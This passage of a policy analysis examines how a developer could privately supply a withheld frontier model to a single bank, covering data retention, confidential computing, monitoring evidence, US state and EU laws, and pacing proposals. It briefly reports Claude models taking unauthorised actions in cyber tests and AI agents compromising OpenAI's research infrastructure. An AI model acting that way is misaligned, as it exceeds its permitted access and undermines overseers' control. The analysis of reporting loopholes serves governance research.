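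Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and outputs, but it can still keep account and billing records. A developer that charges by the token has to count tokens and, if prices differ between models, know which model produced them. Zero data retention therefore hides what C asked but not how much C used, though it makes the work harder to classify in an account of computing use.

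### The fight over Fable's 30 days

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. From the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, business customers on every platform had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider retain prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and each may look harmless alone. Espionage campaigns can also be spread over many sessions. Anthropic promised that its staff could not read stored conversations by default, and that a tamper-proof log would record each time an approved reviewer read one.

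Many customers still objected. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports that companies would have had to notify their own clients of a new data vendor and update their contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. Competitors had kept zero data retention, and Constellation Research called Anthropic's policy a "big unforced error" in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

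At the start of September, alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a compromise it had developed with more than 100 customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready.

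CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2. It offered the temporary exemption only for the Fable models and only for a customer's own internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time filters still applied to all traffic. Another Anthropic help page, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, says Anthropic can expressly authorise zero data retention for an individual organisation. Outsiders have no list of the organisations with this permission.

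Both sides had a reasonable case. A filter that examines one request at a time will miss an attack spread over hundreds, and a bank can't set aside its legal duties just because a supplier wants to look for attackers. Anthropic's announcement includes no figures for how much misuse the 30-day rule caught, so it is hard to judge how much the exemption reduces safety.

The compromise should work well against a thief with stolen credentials or an employee who misuses C's account, because C would want to know about both. It would work less well if C's management had approved the misuse, since the warning would go to the organisation responsible. Anthropic's filters might still stop individual requests, but a government monitor might have to ask C for the stored data.

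Retention rules can leave evidence of who has access to a model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives each model a list of permitted data-retention settings and blocks requests from accounts that use any other setting. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its documentation listed only a setting that shares data with the provider. To enforce this rule, AWS has to check which model an account is requesting, even if nobody stores the prompt.

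### How confidential computing works

A retention clause is a promise, and the customer has to trust the provider to keep it. With confidential computing, hardware keeps the data and the model's weights unreadable to whoever operates the machine. Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs describe a design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). D could use it to install M at bank C as follows:

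1. D encrypts M's weights and copies the encrypted file to C's servers. The decryption key stays in a key management service, which releases it only under conditions that D has set.
2. A server at C starts a protected environment. The processor isolates the environment's memory, so that even the server's own operating system can't read it, and disables debugging tools.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the software in the environment, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs the result. This signed report of which software is running is called an attestation.
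4. The protected environment sends the attestation to the key service, along with a temporary public key. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those D has approved. If they match, it uses the temporary key to encrypt the decryption key, so that only that environment can open it.
5. The protected environment decrypts the weights and runs M. C can also check the attestation, then encrypt its prompts so that only the environment can read them.

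The protection has to include the AI chips, which are separate from the server's main processor. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have it built in. If a chip lacks it, data may travel to the chip unencrypted, which, according to the paper, could allow some attacks to succeed.

The fingerprint in step 3 covers the program that loads the model, and the paper recommends making that program generic so that it can load different models. A valid attestation therefore wouldn't show whether C was running M or last year's model. The key could show which model C was running, as long as D used a separate key for each model and recorded every key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend such records for a different purpose, tracing anyone who decrypts the weights illicitly.

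Where the key service runs affects who holds those records. D could rent the service from the cloud company that hosts M, which is convenient, but the company would then be technically able to obtain the key. D could also run the service on its own machines or inside the protected environment. According to the paper, models needing the highest levels of security effectively require the service to run inside the protected environment. A monitor would have to know which arrangement D had chosen before asking for the log.

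### On the customer's premises

NVIDIA has published a design for running proprietary frontier models on machines that the customer controls. The developer keeps control of the weights but does not see the customer's inputs or outputs. NVIDIA also presents the design as a way to rely less on metered API use. If a customer paid a flat fee, the developer might not know how many tokens the customer used. The design is a template, and its publication is not evidence that any developer has supplied a withheld model this way.

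NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls and what it should not be able to read. The table below combines that list with inferences about what each party would know in practice. The host is whoever operates the machines and could be C's own IT department or a contractor.

| Fact | Developer | Customer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model is running | Knows when the key service releases a key, if it has the log | Yes | Sees that a protected machine is busy |
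| Which version | Yes, from its key and file records | Has the developer's word, but can't inspect the weights | Perhaps, from file names or fingerprints |
| How much it runs | Number of servers started; requests only if someone reports them | Yes, from its own request logs | Chips in use, electricity and network traffic |
| Prompts and outputs | No | Yes | No, unless the customer's application logs them where the host can read them |
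| Readable weights | Yes | No | No |

NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against physical attacks, malicious software from the model's developer or a corrupt administrator of the key service. C would have physical access to the machines in its own building, so D would be putting its most valuable model at risk. C would have to trust the software that D supplied or pay someone to audit it.

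These risks make installing M on C's premises less attractive to D than supplying it over an API from machines D controls. OpenAI kept its Department of War models in the cloud. OpenAI also says, in its security terms for partnerships with other countries, that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. A developer that approves every user probably has a list of them, which a monitor could ask for.

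### What a monitor could learn without reading prompts

If D serves M over an API, D's account and billing records should show which customer used which model, when, and for how many tokens. Zero data retention need not remove any of these records. The monitor could check them against the cloud provider's.

The monitor would need D's key log if M runs on C's premises. If C's 2,000 chips sit in servers of eight and each server fetches M's key when it starts, the log would show 250 releases, which would reveal the version and approximate size of the deployment. Over a six-month hold of 182 days, 2,000 chips can run for at most about 8.7 million chip-hours. The key log would not show how many of those hours C used, but C's request logs or the host's electricity records would give a better estimate.

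D might also have made a second copy of M under another key and left it out of the log. A monitor who relied only on D's records would miss that copy. C's invoices and the host's records come from other organisations, so D would need their help to make those records match its own. For classified work, the monitor would need a clearance to see most of this evidence.

The monitor could establish the exact version by comparing a fingerprint of C's weights file with a fingerprint of the one that outside testers examined, which would reveal any retraining without exposing the weights. Both fingerprints would have to come from the same form of the file, because encrypting identical weights with two different keys produces two different files. Filters that run outside the model would not affect the fingerprint, so the monitor would have to check C's safety settings separately. None of these records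 would show what C uses M for, so the monitor would have to question C's staff or read the prompts to find out.

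## Which laws reach a model supplied to one customer

A monitor could learn most of what D did for bank C from D's billing records and key log, but would need a legal right to see them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on frontier models, and the US government has a voluntary scheme. On a plain reading, all four laws would cover D's supply of M to C and require D to report something about M. None of the four routinely requires D to report that C is the customer.

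Nearly all the duties in these laws apply to a model rather than to each contract for it. They arise when D trains the model or first supplies it to someone, and do not arise again with each new customer. Once D had reported M, it could sell the same version to ten more banks without reporting the new sales.

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already apply. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

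### The meaning of "deploy"

A law's reach depends largely on whether its duties begin when a developer deploys a model or only when it releases one to the public. Stix and colleagues examined this wording in more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included a developer's internal use. A definition wide enough to cover D's own staff should also cover a paying bank. But Stix and colleagues considered what the words could mean under particular interpretations, and a court might choose a narrower one. Their review also appeared in April 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its law.

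California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define it in almost identical words. One third party is enough, even if nobody else knows about the arrangement. D would therefore deploy M by giving C access over an API or by installing a copy in C's building.

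All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside all three laws, however capable it was. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The rest of this section assumes that M and D are over these thresholds.

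C would have no reporting duties of its own under New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only uses, licenses or hosts another developer's model is not a frontier developer under the act. The cloud provider would be exempt for the same reason, so New York would have no second filing to compare with D's.

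### What D would have to publish

All three state laws require D to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If C were M's first customer, the report would be due by the time C got access, even if D planned to release M to the public six months later.

The report must give D's website, a way to contact D, M's release date, the languages and types of output M supports, its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident.

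The laws do not require a transparency report to list customers, prices or the number of users, and they do not expressly require the model's name. But a reader who found a report on a model that was not publicly available would have good reason to suspect a private customer. The laws accept a system card as a transparency report, and Anthropic published such a card for Mythos Preview when only Glasswing's members had the model.

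D could redact the report to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It would then have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A promise of secrecy to C is not one of these grounds, although D might argue that some of the same facts are trade secrets. The power to redact applies only to a document that D publishes, so D could leave large gaps in the report but could not skip it to protect C's privacy.

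A new report is due only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Suppose D has reported M and later gives C a version with fewer safeguards. D might conclude that changing the safeguards did not substantially modify the model, and the public would then have only the report on the safer version. D could also describe M as a modest update of last year's model, but that would be hard to defend if M had needed a new training run.

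### Customer or tester

Under all three laws, giving a third party access to a model for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment. Illinois's law also exempts access given primarily for researching the model. Without such an exception, a developer could hardly have outsiders test a model before writing the report on those tests.

D could use the exception to avoid reporting M, perhaps by calling C a design partner and putting a monthly feedback meeting in the contract. The price would count against this description, because a bank that pays $150 million a year presumably wants to do more than test M for D. C's request logs would also count against it if they showed thousands of employees using M for ordinary banking work. But the laws give no test for which of two purposes is primary. The readings here rest on the text alone, and a court might weigh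 the facts differently.

The extra word in the Illinois exception probably helps D less than it seems to. The exception covers researching "the frontier model", so it would apply to a university that studied how M works. But a drug company that used M to research molecules would still be a customer.

C's status could also change without a new contract. If C tested M for six weeks and then began using it across the bank, D's duty to publish would begin when the primary purpose changed from testing to use. There would be no launch to mark that date, and only D and C would have the records to establish it.

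While the exception applied, C's access could fall outside both the duties on deployment and the duties on internal use. It would not count as deployment, so D would not have to produce a transparency report. The laws don't define internal use, and C's access wouldn't be internal in the ordinary sense because C's employees don't work for D. D could therefore plausibly leave C out of its reports on internal use too.

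If D's own staff ran M and sent the drug company only a report, the arrangement probably wouldn't be deployment under the state definition, because the model would never be "available" for the company to use. It would be internal use, and any risk assessment D made of it would go to officials in confidence. If the company typed its requests into a website that ran M, the case for deployment would be stronger, because the company would be using the model even if it didn't know which one.

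### What officials receive in confidence

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are normally due every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. They go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. All three states exempt these documents from their public records laws.

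These summaries would not have to cover C's use of M. Over two years, officials could receive eight updates on how D uses its models internally, while the only document required for C's deployment might be the transparency report from the day it began.

D would also have to report any "critical safety incident", including one at C. In California, the deadline is 15 days after D discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it is 72 hours after D learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They ask for the date, what happened, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use, but not which customer was involved.

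The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied M, D's most valuable model, from C's server room and nobody was hurt, D would probably not have to report the theft as an incident. D might not know about the theft unless C told it.

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their office addresses, major owners and contacts. Officials will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will know which developers are subject to the law, but not which models they have or who uses them. New York's new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to ask for more without a new statute.

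### When a developer's own promise becomes binding

None of the state laws orders a release hold, but they require a large developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If D's framework said that no outsider would receive a model with certain dangerous capabilities until D had finished particular safeguards, supplying M to C before then would break the law. Early supply probably wouldn't break the law if the framework mentioned only public release.

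D can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. D could therefore adopt a new rule on Monday, give C access on Tuesday and publish the rule four weeks later. D would still have to publish its transparency report on M by Tuesday.

The laws also forbid false or misleading statements. If D said publicly that it was managing M's dangers by keeping M inside the company, while C was using M every day, the attorney general could argue that D had misled people about how it was managing catastrophic risk. A vaguer statement, such as "M is not generally available", would be true. D would have a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

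### Who could check

Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify a developer's reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. The requirement applies from 2028 or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

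The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. To check that D published a report before each new model's first deployment, the auditor would need to know when that deployment began. D's customer contracts and account records are the obvious sources. D could insist that the auditor read them on D's premises and take no notes, but the auditor could still see C's name.

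C's name would probably not go further. The audit report must describe any material departure from the rules, and D must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days. The auditor would have little reason to mention C if D had complied. If D had supplied M without a transparency report, the auditor would have to describe the breach, but D could try to redact C's name.

An employee could also reveal the arrangement. SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract to stop certain employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people most likely to know about C work in sales, finance or customer support, so they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53's new protections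 cover only the developer's employees, not C's staff. Illinois has similar provisions, but Kwon and Casper found none in the RAISE Act.

### If the customer is the federal government

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a developer supplied a model to the Department of War under a contract that forbade disclosing the deployment, the contract could override the developer's duty to publish a report. The exception does not cover contracts with private customers such as banks.

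New York's exceptions include no such rule. They cover academic research at accredited colleges and two state-backed research bodies. D could still redact a New York report for national security or to comply with federal secrecy law. All three states' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a risk assessment could leave out the department's use of M.

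### Penalties compared with the price

A large developer that breaks California's SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would have to publish the basic report but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

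California's maximum penalty for one missing report is $1 million, about 1.3% of the $75 million D would earn from C during the six-month hold. D would earn that $1 million in about two and a half days. The laws do not specify how many violations one secret deployment would involve. If a New York court counted the missing report, a breach of D's framework and a misleading statement separately, and treated the second and third as later violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million, or about 9% of the revenue.

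New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, which would add $182,000 over the hold. None of these sums would make C's contract unprofitable unless D's costs had already used up most of the revenue. A developer might care more about losing the trust of officials and other customers.

### The European Union's terms

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses terms from European product law. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. "Placing on the market" is the first time this happens. The definitions require neither a public offer nor a minimum number of customers. On a plain reading, D would place M on the EU market if C's Frankfurt office were the first European customer. If C used M only in the US, the Act probably wouldn't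 apply to the sale.

"Putting into service" covers supplying an AI system directly to its user, as well as a company's own use of a system it built. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as a fraud-detection service. Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model should count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. D's staff therefore probably couldn't avoid the Act by running M themselves and selling the results to a European drug company. However, recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested.

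The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Because training triggers this duty, the notice could be due before the customer has signed anything. A developer with no plans to supply the model in Europe could argue that the Act does not yet apply.

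Once M is on the market, D must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. The documentation must include M's release date and methods of distribution, but not a list of customers. The Commission can ask for more information to check compliance, and could probably learn C's name if it had a reason to ask. D must also publish a summary of M's training content. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public would therefore probably learn that M existed, but not that C was using it.

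Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must give officials a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get a general description of the developer's safety procedures. Supplying M to C would therefore give the Commission much more information about M, although signatories choose their own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk.

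The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A version of M that D supplied only to a defence ministry could fall under this exclusion, but C's version would not. The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models, so it is less clear whether D's duties for the underlying model would also be removed.

Officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential business information private. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If D's turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several times what C pays for M in a year. As adopted, the Act allows these fines only from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

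### The voluntary federal scheme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attributing American progress partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order rules out mandatory licences or advance clearance for AI models.

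The order instead told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model that reaches a threshold set in that process becomes a "covered frontier model". M might therefore be excellent at finance and still not reach the threshold.

Officials also had until 1 August to design a framework that developers could join. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

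The scheme deals directly with limited releases, whereas the state laws treat them like any other deployment. If D took part and proposed C as a trusted partner, officials would learn C's name before C received M, and the nondisclosure terms protecting the government's early access would keep it from the public. But D could decline to take part, and outsiders could not tell whether M had reached a classified threshold.

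The government did not rely on this framework for its stronger measures that June. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and it knew who the GPT-5.6 partners were five weeks before the framework was due.

### D's contract under each law

The table applies each law to D's supply of M to C. It assumes that D follows the rules, that C uses M for ordinary banking and that the law applies where C uses M. The New York and Illinois entries describe the position from 1 January 2027, except where they give a later date.

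| Law | Does it cover the deployment? | What does D report about M? | Does D have to name C? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, on a plain reading | Notice to the Commission; documentation on request; detailed report if D signed the Code | No, unless the Commission asks | Probably that M exists |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Public transparency report | No | That D has deployed a new model |
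| New York RAISE Act | Yes | The same | No | The same, and that D is a registered developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The same; yearly audit from 2028 | No, but an auditor may find C | The same, and a redacted audit report from 2028 |
| US executive order | Only if D takes part and M reaches the threshold | Early access for the government | Perhaps, when choosing trusted partners | Nothing required |

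If the customer were mainly testing the model, the answers for the three states would change. The developer would owe no transparency report, and the public might learn nothing until the model had a customer that was not mainly testing it.

### Which gaps close when a customer has the model

Kwon and Casper studied the harder case, in which a model never leaves its developer. They compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In each, they examined when duties begin, when a developer must reassess a changed model and what officials can find out. They found three gaps in all four: unclear scope, checks that cannot keep up with a changing system, and officials who know too little to use their powers. They worked from the text of the rules, so their study shows where a developer could escape oversight but not how often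 one has done so.

The gap in scope mostly closes once C has M. The state laws don't define the "extensive" internal use that a developer's framework must address, but D's supply of M to C is deployment even if only three people at the bank use it. The proposed federal law would bar a developer from deploying a model without complying with the law's requirements, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The bar would apply to C's access but not to a purely internal model. Developers could still get around the state laws by using the testing exception or by selling results without giving access to the model.

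The second gap remains almost as large. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, so that by March it may have very different capabilities. D could similarly retrain M on C's data every week, which would give C 26 versions by the end of the hold. D might judge each change too small to report, even if together they produced a substantially different model. A public product usually changes in distinct releases, partly because customers' software depends on it behaving consistently, but a single customer can agree to continual changes.

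The third gap closes only if D obeys the law. A transparency report would give officials a reason to ask who had M, and in Europe the Commission could start from its file on M. If D published nothing, officials would probably have no reason to ask. California's attorney general could sue over the missing report, but would first have to learn from someone at D or C that it was due.

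## What a pause or pacing scheme would count

None of these laws orders a developer to stop work, so a pause would have to come from a company's decision, an agreement between companies or a new rule. Developers paused some of their work in 2026, and researchers proposed several ways of slowing the rest. Nearly all of these schemes restrict training, research or the capability of new models. Most would still let D supply M to bank C, and some would reward D for doing so.

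A scheme can prohibit D's supply of M, permit it but count it, or leave it out. The difference between the last two matters to a monitor because someone has to record a deployment before anyone can count it.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 20 July OpenAI responded to the discovery that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, stopped for two weeks on OpenAI's newest deployment models. On 7 August, OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure computing environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

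OpenAI later published figures on how it reallocated its computing after the August restriction. Within a week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and a 17.2% rise in the allocation to other classes offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the computing OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. If D's computing were split and reduced in the same proportions, restricting its newest model would free about 75,000 of its 500,000 chips, while C needs only 2,000.

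Anthropic paused some model testing and training after three incidents in which its Claude models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September. Around 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had paused new features.

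Neither account mentions any interruption for customers. In the first days of September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI began supplying Astra, while some of Anthropic's riskier training was still on hold.

D could have copied all of these measures and still supplied M to C. The security rule of 7 August would have affected C the most. If M could run only in D's most secure data centres, D could not install a copy in C's building but might still serve C over an API.

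### What the letter asked for

In late July, employees of US frontier developers published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

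The signatories were worried about AI research, which does not include a bank's use of M to check loan documents. They also asked for tools that would make pacing possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Amodei's call in September was more direct, but it did not bind Anthropic. The company says in its share-offering document that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

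### A limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the letter. In September he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he called on developers to slow down by agreeing on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

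Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22. Their average, 0.75, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^0.75, or about 2.1. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

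OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this text, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and it would reach about 50% in the range he is concerned about.

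Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes. Suppose developers agreed on 0.72. If M scored 0.76, D could train it and supply it to anyone, including C. If M scored 0.71, D would have broken the agreement by training it, whether or not C used it. A monitor could establish either fact by testing the underlying model, without knowing that C existed. The proposal doesn't specify what should happen to a model that had passed the limit before the agreement began.

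The testing provisions in Pachocki's proposal come closest to addressing customers. He wants shared norms for evaluating the most capable models to be in place by the time those models are "first used". D's own staff would almost certainly have used M before C did, so the tests would be due before C's contract began.

Perplexity also does not measure much of what makes a model useful. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi reads OpenAI's graph, pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore probably have allowed GPT-5.2. It would also not count changes D made to M for C after pre-training, such as retraining it on the bank's records or removing safeguards.

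Developers are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and use different test sets. Microsoft showed that a comparison is possible when both match. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, divided into tokens the same way, and reported 0.819. Comparing every developer this way would require OpenAI to share its private test set with all its rivals, or the industry to agree on a new one. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

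A joint limit would also carry legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A joint promise not to serve customers would probably look even more like a restriction on output than a joint promise not to train, so developers have a reason to leave contracts like C's out of any agreement they make without government backing.

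### Rules on how a developer uses its chips

In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call the options tentative and developed them in less than a week. They suggest starting with the simplest and moving towards more effective options that are harder to carry out.

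The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a developer keeps internal. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power for external inference. D would have to stop training and research but could keep serving C. It would also have to find enough customers to use the chips freed from research, or leave those chips idle.

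Under the next option, a developer would use at least, say, 70% of its computing for external inference and 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes. Of D's 500,000 chips, 350,000 would have to serve customers and 125,000 would go to published safety work, leaving 25,000 for everything else. C's 2,000 chips, which are 0.4% of D's total, would count towards the 70%. If D's other customers used 69.8% of its chips, C's use would bring D above the minimum.

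D would then have a reason to show C's contract to the auditor, which reverses the usual problem with private deployments. The auditor would want evidence that the work was for an outside customer. But the auditor could check the contract in confidence and report only D's total, so the public and C's competitors might still know nothing about the deployment.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also want to encourage customer use. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers also want policies to avoid slowing that spread. M is existing AI in the sense that D has finished training it,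 but a regulator might think differently about a model that D had withheld because it was dangerous.

Another proposal, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends a hard cap on the computing a company uses for internal research and development. C's use would not count towards the cap. The essay rejects token taxes, data centre moratoriums and six-month training pauses because each would have significant downsides when used alone. But a token tax might be better than a research cap for detecting private customers, since D would presumably owe tax on every token it sold to C and have to keep records of the sales.

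Rules of this kind assume that computing power is the bottleneck in research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested part of this assumption by cataloguing 36 improvements in pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating how much computing each took to develop. Among those that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, but Barnett doubts that caps on computing would be enough by themselves. If he is right, failing to count a small amount of research could matter more than failing to count a large customer.

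Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing immediately, with almost no preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees about the law. The commenter argues that no current statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability caps, so officials would have to stretch emergency or defence powers that no one has used to pace a technology.

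### Waiting periods and risk limits

Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting which models a company may use to automate AI research, as an alternative to fixed shares of computing. For example, the company could be limited to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If D finished training M in January, its researchers could not use M to develop the next model until October. But D could sell M to C in January, so for nine months a customer such as a bank could make full use of a model that D's researchers could not use for their main work.

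In the literature on pacing, "deployment lag" usually refers to this. The term can mislead, because the "deployment" is internal and the customer can have the model before the lag ends. The rule would be harder to apply if C were also developing AI, since M would then be doing AI research outside D. That research would count only if the rule covered customers' research as well as the developer's own.

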